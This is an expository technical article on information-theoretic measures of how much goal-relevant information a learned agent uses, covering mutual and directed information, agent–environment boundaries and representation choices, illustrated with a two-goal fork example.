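# Estimating how much goal-relevant information a learned agent uses

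## The information a policy uses and the information its goal requires

An agent that pursues a goal has to act differently when the goal or its surroundings change. A delivery robot that turns left at every junction, whatever the address on the parcel, does not use the address. Information theory measures this kind of dependence in bits. An agent's used information is the number of bits about its situation and goal that are reflected in its choice of action. A task's required information is the smallest number of bits that any agent could use and still perform the task to a stated standard. An agent can use more information than its task requires, sometimes much more.

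Both ideas come from artificial-life research, which studies organisms through minimal models. Senses and brains use energy, so it is natural to ask how little information a creature needs. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance*, Polani, Martinetz and Kim (2001) assigned equal probability to the best actions in each state of the world, then measured in bits how much those actions depended on the state. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) added goals in *What do You Want to do Today?*, and machine-learning researchers have since adopted the quantity. *InfoBot* (2019) describes a training method that penalizes a neural-network agent for using goal information, so that the agent falls back on a default behaviour wherever the goal makes too little difference. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026)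 study networks that receive a goal as an extra input, and find that imitation training on distant goals makes such a network worse at reaching nearby ones too. They suggest, using the same quantity, that this happens because distant goals carry little information about the next action, so training leaves the network less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state.

### State, action, goal, policy and utility

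S is the state, the situation in which the agent has to choose, A is the action it takes, and G is its goal. Capital letters stand for variables and small letters for particular values. A policy π(a|s,g) gives the probability of each action a in state s under goal g. If the policy always chooses the same action in the same state under the same goal, every probability is 0 or 1. Utility, U(s,g,a), scores the action. For a single choice, the score can be 1 for success and 0 for failure, so average utility is the success rate. For longer tasks, van Dijk and colleagues use the reward the agent can expect from that point on. G is only the variable that determines which outcomes earn reward, and van Dijk and colleagues do not assume that an organism whose behaviour looks goal-directed explicitly represents the goal.

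A small example, the two-goal fork, is enough for most of what follows. A corridor ends in a fork, and the goal is on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2. The agent receives the goal, turns once, and scores 1 if it turns towards the goal and 0 if it turns away. Because there is only one state, any information the agent uses to choose its turn must come from the goal.

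### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Logarithms to base 2 give a result in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with only one possible value has 0. (Machine-learning code usually takes natural logarithms and returns nats; 1 nat is 1.443 bits.) For the goal at the fork,

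H(G) = 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits

This is less than the one bit of a fair coin flip, because guessing left is correct four times in five. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y.

The difference between the entropy before and the entropy after is the mutual information:

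I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is never negative, is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and cannot exceed the entropy of either. An agent with two possible actions therefore uses at most 1 bit per choice, no matter how much information its inputs contain. If a third variable Z is known, every term is conditioned on it: I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Mutual information is also symmetric, so the information that the goal contributes to the action equals the information that an onlooker gains about the goal by watching the action. Van Dijk and colleagues observe that an agent conceals its goal by using less information about it. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) describes a later method in which the sign of one coefficient in the training objective determines whether agents hide or share their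 goals.

An agent's actions can carry information about a fact the agent does not know. Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*, simulated agents that search ten places for a treasure and avoid those they have already found empty. Although none of the agents they observed had found the treasure yet, a single action of a randomly chosen agent carried about 0.042 bits of information about the treasure's location.

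One more quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same values:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂( p(x) / q(x) )

Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, explain KL divergence as the average extra code length from assuming q when the true distribution is p. It is zero only if p and q are the same, infinite if q rules out something that p allows, and generally different if p and q are swapped. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of the agent's policy under each goal from its policy averaged over all goals. An agent that always turns correctly at the fork goes left 80% of the time, so its averaged policy is 0.8 left and 0.2 right. The divergence is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322 bits when the goal is on the left and log₂(1/0.2) = 2.322 bits when it is on the right. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these again give 0.722 bits, nearly two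 thirds of which come from the right-hand goal, even though it occurs only 20% of the time.

### Three forms of used information

With two inputs, state and goal, there are several dependences one might want to measure.

I(S;A) = Σ p(s) KL( π(·|s) ‖ p(·) )

measures how closely the agent fits its actions to its situation, with the goal held fixed or averaged out. Here π(·|s) is the policy averaged over the goals that occur in state s, and p(·) is its average over the states as well. Deng and Haith (2024), in *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck*, give the plain meaning with a tennis example. A novice swings the same way whatever the spin on the ball. An expert adjusts the stroke to the spin, and the adjustment costs bits.

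I(G;A|S) = Σ p(s,g) KL( π(·|s,g) ‖ π(·|s) )

answers the question of goal-directedness proper. Suppose an onlooker already sees the state. How much better could that onlooker predict the action after learning the goal as well? If the answer is 0 bits, the agent would behave identically under every goal that can occur in that state.

I(S,G;A) = I(S;A) + I(G;A|S)

is the total, everything that the two inputs together contribute to the action. It is the right figure for someone who cares about the overall processing load and has no reason to separate the goal from the rest.

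At the fork, I(S;A) is 0 and the other two forms are equal. They differ if the agent can enter the same junction from the south or the north with equal probability, while the goal lies west with probability 0.8 and east with probability 0.2. "Left" now means west for an agent from the south and east for an agent from the north. An agent that always turns toward the goal goes left half the time, so H(A) is 1 bit. Someone who knows only the entrance can guess the turn correctly four times in five, so I(S;A) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The goal supplies the remaining 0.722 bits, for a total of 1 bit.

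The same junction shows why conditioning on S matters. Without it, the mutual information between goal and action, I(G;A), is exactly 0 because the agent turns left half the time whichever side the goal is on. An investigator who recorded the goals and turns but not the entrance would conclude that the agent ignores its goal, even though it is perfectly goal-directed.

### What the goal requires

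All three forms describe a single given policy. *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies* (Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues, 2006) uses an example with two states and two actions to show why this is not enough to describe a task. Only action 1 is optimal in state 1, but both actions are optimal in state 2. Suppose the states are equally likely and an agent tosses a coin to choose its action in state 2. It never makes a mistake, and its actions carry 0.311 bits of information about the state. An agent that takes action 1 in both states also never makes a mistake but uses no information about the state, so the task does not require the 0.311 bits that the first agent's policy uses.

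The remedy is to take the minimum over policies. Salge and Polani give the definition in its cleanest form for states: collect every policy whose average utility is at least u, and take the smallest mutual information found among them. van Dijk and colleagues apply the same idea to goals, and their relevant goal information is

the minimum of I(G;A|S) over all policies π(a|s,g) with average utility of at least u

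They express the demand on utility through a weight β, minimising I(G;A|S) − β × (average utility). A large β favours performance and a small β favours saving bits; as β goes to infinity, only optimal policies remain. Sweeping β from low to high traces out the information–utility curve, which gives the information required for each level of utility.

The information a task requires depends on the level of utility demanded, so a figure quoted without that level means little. Polani and colleagues illustrate this with a quiz show in which one of two doors, with equal chances, hides 100,000 units and the other hides nothing. Choosing correctly takes 1 bit. If the poorer door instead hides 99,999 units, a contestant who insists on the strict optimum still needs the full bit, although the wrong door loses only 1 unit. In a larger example, they model a colony of cells that can reproduce only after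 it has grown to 100. At each step the colony stakes some of its cells on growth. These double in number with probability 0.4 and otherwise die, while half of the cells held back are lost to decay. The optimal strategy needs 4.84 bits about the colony's current size and succeeds with an average probability of 0.28. Lowering the required average to 0.27 reduces the information needed to 1.73 bits, and with almost no information the colony can still achieve 0.20.

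Decision theorists had already defined a value of information, the gain in utility from learning something, measured in the same units as the utility, such as money. Required information is instead the number of bits needed to reach a given utility, so it can be compared between tasks with quite different rewards.

In the fork example, suppose an agent errs 10% of the time whatever the goal. It turns left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the entropy of its action is 0.827 bits. Once the goal is known, the entropy falls to 0.469 bits, which is due to the 10% error rate. The agent therefore uses the difference, 0.358 bits, of information about the goal. Several other policies are useful to compare with this one.

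| Policy at the fork | Success rate | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 80% | 0 |
| Always turns towards the goal | 100% | 0.722 |
| Errs 10% of the time whatever the goal | 90% | 0.358 |
| Correct when the goal is left, tosses a coin when it is right | 90% | 0.269 |
| Always turns away from the goal | 0% | 0.722 |

The agent that tosses a coin succeeds as often as the agent that errs 10% of the time on every goal, but it uses a quarter less information because it makes all its mistakes on the rare goal. Any policy that succeeds 90% of the time must use at least 0.253 bits, and a policy can reach that minimum by dividing the same 10% of errors slightly differently between the goals.

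Someone who studied only the agent that uses 0.358 could not discover the figure of 0.253, however much they tested that agent. The information an agent uses can be computed as an average over the behaviour of a given policy, but finding what the goal requires means searching over policies, most of which nobody has trained or ever will. Still, the information any policy uses, if measured correctly, is an upper limit on the information required to reach that policy's level of utility.

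In the last row of the table, an agent that always turns away from the goal uses exactly as many bits as one that always reaches it, because mutual information measures dependence regardless of whether it helps. Any report of used bits should therefore also include the success rate.

### The bits depend on how often each state and goal occurs

Every formula above contains p(s), p(g) or both, so the same policy can have very different scores depending on these distributions. The agent that always turns correctly uses 1 bit if the two goals are equally likely, but only 0.081 bits if the goal is on the left 99 times in 100. The required information also depends on how often each goal occurs. For 90% success, it is 0.531 bits when the goals are equally likely. The agent with 10% errors everywhere uses the same amount in that case, so the gap between used and required information closes. When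 the goal is on the left 99 times in 100, the required information is 0, since an agent that always turns left already exceeds 90% success.

The early papers settled the matter by assumption. Polani and colleagues take p(s) as given, and van Dijk and colleagues make every goal equally likely. In machine learning, the choice is often implicit in the training set-up. A common practice is to label each recorded action with a state the agent later reached, as if that state had been the goal. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if the recorded behaviour depended only on the current state, the mutual information between action and goal in such data never increases as the goal is taken from further ahead. Their example is a robot that has to place three objects. It can reach the same final arrangement by placing them in up to six different orders, so the final arrangement reveals little about which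 object it picked up first, whereas the arrangement just after that action reveals this almost completely. The theorem applies to the data and not to the network trained on them, but in both cases values of I(G;A|S) for goals a few steps away are not directly comparable with values for goals a hundred steps away.

States raise a further difficulty, because an agent's actions influence which states it reaches. If the corridor continues beyond the fork and the agent always turns correctly, its position in the left arm reveals its goal. I(G;A|S) is therefore 0 there whatever the agent does next, even though the goal determined which way it turned at the fork. Adding up bits over a whole episode requires a quantity defined for sequences, such as directed information.

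Measures also differ in the distribution they compare the policy with. In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) review several measures of the information an agent processes over a sequence of decisions, and find that this is typically how they differ. One of them compares the policy with a uniform choice among all actions, so the agent that always turns left at the fork scores a full bit, although it responds to nothing. Mutual information compares the agent's policy with its own average, so the same agent scores 0. Archer and colleagues object to the uniform comparison on similar grounds. If the goal is only ever to the north or the east, they argue, the agent never needs half of the actions, and a sensible measure should not raise its score for leaving them out.

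### Four obstacles in practice

The calculation for the fork is simple enough for a pocket calculator, but a trained network presents four obstacles. First, the sums run over every state, goal and action, and nobody can enumerate all camera images. *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the classical procedure for computing such minima, as impractical in high dimensions. Second, estimates from samples avoid the enumeration but introduce errors. Zhou and colleagues find the quantity so hard to measure in a network that they instead examine how strongly the action responds to small changes in the goal, which they state is not an estimate of I(G;A|S). Third, the representation of the goal can discard relevant information before anything is measured. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*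 (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent on a number line that receives its goal only as a distance, so a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right produce the same input even though they require opposite moves. Fourth, the investigator has to decide what counts as the agent. If a planner gives intermediate targets to a controller, the goal is the intermediate target when only the controller counts as the agent, and the final destination when both do. These two choices can give different numbers of bits for the same machine.

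## Deciding what counts as the agent and what as its environment

A trained policy usually runs alongside other programs that prepare its inputs, store its notes and convert its outputs into motor commands. An investigator sets the agent boundary by deciding which of these programs belong to the agent. Anything the agent receives across the boundary is an input, anything it sends back is an action, and anything kept inside the boundary from one step to the next is memory.

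### The cut at the output

A robot arm might have a planner that picks one of four waypoints and a motor controller that then drives seven joints towards it. If the agent is the planner alone, its action is the waypoint, and it uses at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per choice. If the agent includes the controller, its action is a set of seven torques. With 256 levels for each torque, the maximum is 7 × 8 = 56 bits per command, and finer levels would raise it.

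The arm may stay far below either upper limit, and the choice of boundary between agent and environment matters less for measuring goal information than for measuring total processing load. Suppose the controller learns about the destination only from the waypoint. Then, given the state, the torques can carry no more information about the destination than the waypoint does, so I(G;A|S) is at most 2 bits for a single command. I(S;A) has no such limit, because the torques also depend on the joint angles and the weight of the load.

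That protection is lost when the investigator sums the information over commands. If the controller issues 100 commands for each waypoint, the planner's choice among four waypoints carries at most 2 bits, but the sum of I(G;A|S) over the commands can reach 200 bits because it can count the same 2 bits once for each command.

### The cut at the input

Programs that learn to play Atari games usually shrink each screen image before passing it to a neural network. The shrinking step can count as part of the game or as part of the player. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that for many learning algorithms this choice doesn't affect what the program does. It does affect the quantity the program is supposed to learn, which is the best future reward obtainable after each action in each state.

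Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one available action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner cannot tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If this limitation counts as part of the agent, the prediction is wrong in both situations, and a standard theorem guarantees only that the average reward is at least −0.5. If it counts as part of the environment, there is one situation, the prediction is correct, and the same theorem guarantees 0.5. The agent's actual average reward is 0.5 under both descriptions.

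The total used information, I(S,G;A), is the same whether a module is counted as part of the agent or part of its environment, provided that the module turns each input into exactly one output and the rest of the agent receives nothing else. This is because the action then depends on the raw input only through the module's output.

The split of that total between state and goal can still change. At the junction with a south and a north entrance, an agent that always turns correctly uses 0.278 bits about the entrance and 0.722 about the goal. A navigation module could convert the goal's compass direction into "on your left" or "on your right" and pass only that to the rest of the agent. If we count this module as part of the environment, the goal input is left or right with equal probability and the agent follows it, so the agent uses one bit from the goal input and none from the entrance.

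The total also depends on whether a module with some randomness counts as part of the agent. Suppose the agent at the fork receives its goal by radio, the receiver swaps left and right in one message out of ten, and the agent always obeys the message it receives. If the receiver is part of the agent, this is the agent that errs 10% of the time whatever the goal, and it uses 0.358 bits. If the receiver is part of the environment, the agent's input is the message as received, which reads "left" 74% of the time. Because the agent always follows this message, it uses the message's full entropy, 0.827 bits. The success rate also rises, from 90% when measured against the true goal to 100% when measured against the message.

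Even a random number generator has to be assigned to either the agent or its environment. Jiang notes that if the definition of the state includes the generator, a game that looked random becomes fully deterministic. The choice also changes how much information is used by the agent that turns left when the goal is left and tosses a coin when it is right. If the coin is part of the agent, the agent uses 0.269 bits about the goal. If the coin is an observed part of the state, I(G;A|S) is 0.361 bits: half the time the coin would send the agent left under either goal, and half the time the agent turns correctly and uses 0.722 bits. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, describe a case with a larger difference, in which a fair coin decides whether a device passes on a bit unchanged or flips it. The mutual information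 between input and output is 0 for someone who cannot see the coin, but for any fixed result of the toss the output always changes with the input, which amounts to 1 bit.

### Memory inside, notes outside

An agent can keep its memory in a recurrent state, which is a set of numbers that a neural network passes from one step to the next, or in a notes file that it writes and later rereads. This difference affects the estimated number of bits of goal-relevant information more than any other choice of boundary between agent and environment discussed so far.

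In a variant of the fork example, a sign at the start of the corridor shows where the goal is. The agent reads the sign at step 1, walks on, and always turns the correct way at step 10, when the sign is out of sight and the view is the same in every episode. The obvious calculation is to sum the mutual information between the current observation and the current action over all steps.

If the recurrent memory counts as part of the agent, the observation at the turn provides 0 bits of information because it never varies. The earlier steps also contribute 0 bits, since the agent keeps walking whatever the sign shows. The total is therefore 0 bits, even though the agent always reaches its goal.

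If a notes file counts as part of the environment, writing to it is an action and the note is an observation. At step 1 the agent sees the sign and writes "left" or "right", which carries 0.722 bits. At step 10 it reads the note and turns accordingly, which carries another 0.722 bits. The sum is 1.444 bits, twice the entropy of the goal.

The same duplication would appear if an investigator treated the recurrent state as an input to the network's later layers, because that in effect moves the state outside the agent.

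### Directed information

Both results are wrong as answers to the question of how much the sign contributed to the agent's behaviour. The first calculation ignores what the agent saw earlier, and the second ignores what its own actions had already revealed. Directed information corrects both:

I(O→A) = Σₜ I(O₁,…,Oₜ ; Aₜ | A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁)

Here Oₜ is the observation at step t, just before the action Aₜ. Each term measures how much the observations up to and including Oₜ improve the prediction of Aₜ, given the earlier actions.

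If memory counts as part of the agent, the term at step 10 includes the sign the agent saw at step 1 and is 0.722 bits. If the agent's notes count as part of the environment, the term at step 1 is 0.722 bits and the term at step 10 is 0, because anyone who knows what the agent wrote can predict the turn.

| Step | Per-step information, memory inside | Per-step information, notes outside | Directed information, memory inside | Directed information, notes outside |
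|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reads the sign) | 0 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 |
| 2 to 9 (walks) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (turns) | 0 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 1.444 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the concept of directed information to Hans Marko, who in the 1960s wanted to describe a dialogue between two parties and tested his measures on the interaction of two monkeys. In 1990, James Massey gave the definition its present form for communication channels with feedback, where the sender can adjust to what has already arrived. Control engineers now use directed information to study the trade-off between a controller's performance and the amount of communication it needs from a distant sensor, which is close to the idea of required information.

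A small change isolates the goal's contribution over an episode:

Σₜ I(G ; Aₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁)

This sum cannot exceed H(G), no matter how long the episode lasts. It also corrects the count for the robot arm, since 100 commands that all serve one waypoint now contribute at most 2 bits in total.

The match at 0.722 bits is partly a coincidence, because the agent wrote down exactly what it later used. Suppose the sign also comes in one of eight equally likely colours, and the agent notes the colour but never acts on it. If the notes count as part of the environment, the colour adds 3 bits and directed information rises to 3.722 bits. If they count as part of the agent, it is still 0.722. Suppose instead that damp swaps "left" and "right" in one note out of ten. With the notes outside the agent, writing contributes 0.722 bits and the turn adds 0.469, because what the agent wrote no longer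 determines which way it will go. The total is 1.191 bits. With the notes inside, the damp is a fault in the agent's memory, and the figure is 0.358 bits. Directed information stops the investigator from counting the same bits twice, but the result can still depend on where the boundary is drawn.

The choice of boundary between agent and environment also affects when observations influence actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) generalizes directed information so that it can be measured from any interval of observations to any interval of actions. The directed information from the observations at steps 1 to 4 to the actions at steps 5 to 10 is 0.722 bits if the memory counts as part of the agent. It is 0 if the notes count as part of the environment, because the sign has then already had its whole effect at step 1.

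### Feedback from actions to observations

A simpler remedy is to use the ordinary mutual information between the whole observation and action sequences, but this fails when actions affect later observations, as they do for almost any agent that moves. It does give 0.722 bits for both versions of the fork.

Suppose an agent ignores the sign and tosses a fair coin to choose an arm at the fork. The walls of the left arm are red and those of the right arm are blue. The colour the agent sees after turning is determined by the turn, so the observation and action sequences share 1 bit. The directed information from observations to actions is correctly 0, because nothing the agent saw influenced its choice.

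A conservation law accounts for the missing bit. Abel and colleagues take it from earlier work by Massey:

I(O;A) = I(O→A) + Σₜ₌₂ I(A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁ ; Oₜ | O₁,…,Oₜ₋₁)

The last sum is the flow from actions back to later observations, which in this example is the full 1 bit. Mutual information equals directed information when there is no return flow and otherwise overstates it, as *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) also explains. According to that review, the plain definition of directed information, applied in both directions, gives two values that do not add up to the mutual information. At the original one-step fork, each direction would give 0.722 bits, for a total of 1.444, because both count the link between an observation and the action in the same step. To avoid this double counting, the return flow has to start one step later, as it does in the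 law above.

The name "directed information" covers more than one formula. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value in Markov Decision Processes*, give the agent a memory of the previous state and action and condition on both, so that each term becomes I(Sₜ;Aₜ|Sₜ₋₁,Aₜ₋₁). The advantage is a recursion like the one for reward, in which the information from now on equals the information at the next step plus the expected information after that. But this version counts only information that the previous state and action don't already provide. If they fully determine the next state, every term is 0, so even a flawless agent in a deterministic maze scores 0. A reported figure should therefore be accompanied by its conditioning variables. Estimates from data also need some caution, since Tsur and colleagues describe directed information as hard to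 quantify when sequences have long memory.

### Whether the boundary is there to be found

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) think that the observer has to choose the boundary between agent and environment. They start from a common account of agency with four conditions: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior commitment by the observer. To illustrate this for the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. In some activities the stick is naturally part of the person, and in others it is a separate object.

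The mathematics doesn't help an observer decide which part of a system is the agent. In the paper on plasticity, Abel and colleagues define an agent as a rule that turns histories into actions and an environment as a rule that turns histories into observations. Swapping the action and observation symbols turns every agent into an environment.

One could object that this point is trivial, because a different boundary picks out a different system, just as a car with its passengers weighs more than the car alone. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that their case rests on all four conditions, not on the boundary alone. For the measurement of bits, though, the objection seems right. The figures of 0.358 and 0.827 for the agent with the radio are both correct, because one describes the agent with its receiver and the other the agent without it. Abel and colleagues do not provide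 a way to choose between boundaries. They call their argument purely philosophical, offer no formal proof, and leave open which principles for selecting a frame are defensible.

Jiang's work suggests a partial solution: look for statements that hold wherever the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Jiang rewrites the theorem about the two situations so that it refers to states only through the learner's candidate functions, averaged over ordinary data. The new version guarantees 0.5 under both boundaries. The total I(S,G;A) is similarly stable as long as the disputed module is deterministic.

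Other researchers propose identifying the agent by experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Its first example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, choosing whether to go left or right. Ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, lets the mouse find out, and checks whether it changes its choice. The experimenter also varies how often the mouse slips. An algorithm then uses the mouse's responses to work out which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adapt to a wider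 pipe.

The test puts the agent's boundary in an unexpected place, around the trained network and its training process together. A network with frozen weights generally fails the test on its own, because it would behave the same way if its actions came to have different effects. Most measurements of used information concern the frozen network, and the number of bits it uses is well defined whether or not it counts as an agent.

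Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to a learning system with two parts, a critic that predicts rewards and an actor that follows the critic's advice. When all the variables are included, the method finds two agents with different objectives. When fewer are included, it finds only one. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate. They reject a third, in which only the critic is an agent, because it would lead an analyst to conclude that the system is not trying to influence its reward. The experiments can therefore rule out a boundary between agent and environment, but they cannot identify a single correct one because, as Kenton and colleagues concede, what counts as a decision or an objective depends on which variables the modeller included. Abel and colleagues quote this concession in support of their own view.

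Attempts to infer the boundary from a system's internal or informational structure run into the same difficulty. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) starts from a machine whose boundary has already been chosen, and looks for a consistent interpretation of it as solving a decision problem in which part of the world is hidden. The criterion is also easy to meet, since even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences the hidden world. LuValle and colleagues measure how far a disturbance travels out of a chosen region, into it, and within it. For a simple control task, they construct controllers with identical information profiles, some of which succeed while others do the opposite of what the task needs. Patterns of information flow can therefore show that two parts of a system interact strongly, but not which part, if any, is regulating the other.

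Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument is mainly about how to specify the goal, and the boundary between agent and environment matters only as part of the formal model. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. These are different goals, and the mouse's behaviour rarely shows which one it has. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good, so aimless wandering is indistinguishable from a search. They conclude that a measurement shows how well a system fits the model the observer chose for it.

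Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that a goal has no unique signature in the weights, though they grant that the classifiers may be at fault. The result has little bearing on used information, which depends on inputs and outputs and doesn't require locating a goal in the weights.

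The argument about vague goals applies, but less severely than one might expect. Suppose the goal at the fork also specifies cheddar or brie with equal probability, and the agent ignores the type of cheese. The entropy of the goal rises from 0.722 to 1.722 bits, while the used information stays at 0.722 bits. Extra distinctions that the agent ignores don't change the used information, so the greater risk is that the investigator leaves out distinctions the agent may respond to.

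Rajcic and Søgaard themselves raise a practical reply, that a measure can be useful as a heuristic even if goals are elusive in theory. They accept this, provided that researchers make their modelling assumptions prominent and keep to suitable settings. The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The number of bits depends on S, G, A and their distributions, but two laboratories that agree on those should get the same number, apart from estimation error. Nobody in this dispute has shown how to obtain the variables without making a choice.

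### Measuring at two boundaries

An investigator has to choose where to draw the boundary between agent and environment, and should state that choice and test how much the results depend on it. LuValle and colleagues treat the boundary as part of the experimental specification, along with the scale and duration of the observations. They propose robustness across plausible boundaries as a future criterion for what counts as an individual system.

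1. State the cut. Go through the preprocessing, the memory, the random number generator and the low-level controllers, and record for each whether it is inside or outside. Record the length of a time step and what counts as one action.
2. Choose a second cut that a colleague with a different purpose could defend. A notes file belongs inside if the question is how much the sign influenced the turn. It belongs outside if other people or programs can edit it, because the agent is then exposed to whatever they write.
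3. Repeat the measurement with the same formula, on the same episodes and with the same frequencies of goals. For agents with memory, use directed information at both cuts.
4. Report both numbers, each with its own success rate.

The second boundary between agent and environment should be one that a researcher could reasonably have chosen, because almost any result will hold when only an irrelevant component is moved, and almost none will hold when the boundary runs through the middle of a network layer.

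A gap between the two numbers helps locate the fault. The agent with the faulty radio uses 0.827 bits about the message it receives and 0.358 bits about the true goal. An engineer who had only the lower figure might retrain the policy to pay more attention to its goal. An engineer who had both figures, and knew that the agent's success rate was 100% when measured against the message, would repair the receiver instead of retraining the policy.

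## Choosing how states, goals and actions are represented

After drawing the agent boundary, an investigator must decide how to record what crosses it. The state of a robot at a junction could be recorded as the pixels of its camera image, the positions and speeds stored in a simulator, a latent vector (a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image), or a label that depends on the goal, such as "the goal is on your left". Some of these choices leave the number of bits unchanged and others lower it. If the actions are continuous, the resolution of the recording can affect the number of bits more than the agent's behavior does.

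### Re-encoding and merging

The data-processing inequality covers most of these cases. For any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Applying a function t to X cannot add information about Y. If t is invertible, X can be recovered from t(X), so both carry the same information about Y. Converting a position from metres to feet therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the extreme case of a message encrypted with a known public key. The encrypted message has the same mutual information with any other variable as the plain text, although nobody without enormous computing power could read it. These equalities hold for the true mutual information, but estimates from samples may still differ greatly between raw images and compact vectors.

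A function that is not invertible merges states. The chain rule that splits the total into I(S;A) and I(G;A|S) also gives the exact loss:

I(S,G;A) − I(t(S),G;A) = I(S;A|t(S),G)

The right-hand side is 0 if, for each goal, the policy behaves identically in all the states that t merges, and positive otherwise. For example, if the policy ignores wallpaper, t can merge states that differ only in their wallpaper and the right-hand side will still be 0.

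Merging states can only lower I(S;A) and the total, but it can raise or lower I(G;A|S). The junction with a south and a north entrance shows this, again for an agent that always turns correctly.

| What S records | I(S;A) | I(G;A\|S) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image, with a flag visible at the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Simulator variable for the entrance | 0.278 | 0.722 | 1 |
| Latent vector that is the same for both entrances | 0 | 0 | 0 |
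| Label: "goal on your left" or "goal on your right" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the image already shows the goal, so knowing G doesn't help predict A. The agent's position has the same effect once it is past the fork. Removing the flag from S merges states that differ only in the flag and raises I(G;A|S) from 0 to 0.722. In the third row, an encoder trained for another purpose gives two similar-looking entrances the same vector, which reduces the information to 0.

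Simulator variables are usually the best choice where they exist, and using them need not lose information even if the policy sees only images. The inequality has a more general form: if X affects Y only through W, then I(X;Y) is at most I(W;Y) and at most I(X;W). The program that draws the image from the simulator's full state is deterministic, like the modules at the agent boundary, so the total is the same whether S is the full state or the image. The full state has to include lighting, textures and anything else that changes the image. If the investigator records only positions, the total is a lower limit.

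Latent vectors need a similar check. If the vector comes from the agent's own encoder and is the only input to the rest of the policy, it contains everything that can affect the action. A vector from a separately trained encoder may leave out some of that information. The same problem can arise with goals, as with the agent on the number line that receives its goal only as a distance.

### Infinite information

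Suppose a network deterministically maps a continuous state to a steering command. H(A|S) is then 0, so I(S;A) equals H(A), the number of bits needed to write down the command. Each decimal digit can take up to 3.32 bits, and a real number has infinitely many digits. If the command varies continuously with the state, then however many digits are written down, later ones still depend on the state, so I(S;A) is infinite.

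*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) contains a theorem to this effect for networks with several common activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that each artificial neuron applies to its input. The theorem covers tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU. It requires inputs that are at least partly continuous. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) restates the precise condition as a component with a continuous density on a bounded, closed set.

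Using a finite set of recorded states avoids the infinity but gives an equally uninformative number. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, explains that most networks give every input in a dataset a different output, so the mutual information is the logarithm of the number of inputs. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) reports that this is almost always true even of a layer with a single neuron. An investigator who logs the exact commands will therefore find 10 bits with 1,024 distinct states and 12 bits with 4,096, whatever the agent has learned.

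The problem does not arise at the original fork, where two possible actions limit the answer to 1 bit. A finite set of goals also limits I(G;A|S), but even a correct value can include differences between actions that have no effect on the outcome. For example, a driver at the fork might give a steering command of 0.503 when the goal is on the left and 0.504 when it is on the right. The car goes the same way in both cases, but the command still identifies the goal, so I(G;A|S) is the full 0.722 bits, the same as for a driver who steers hard left or hard right.

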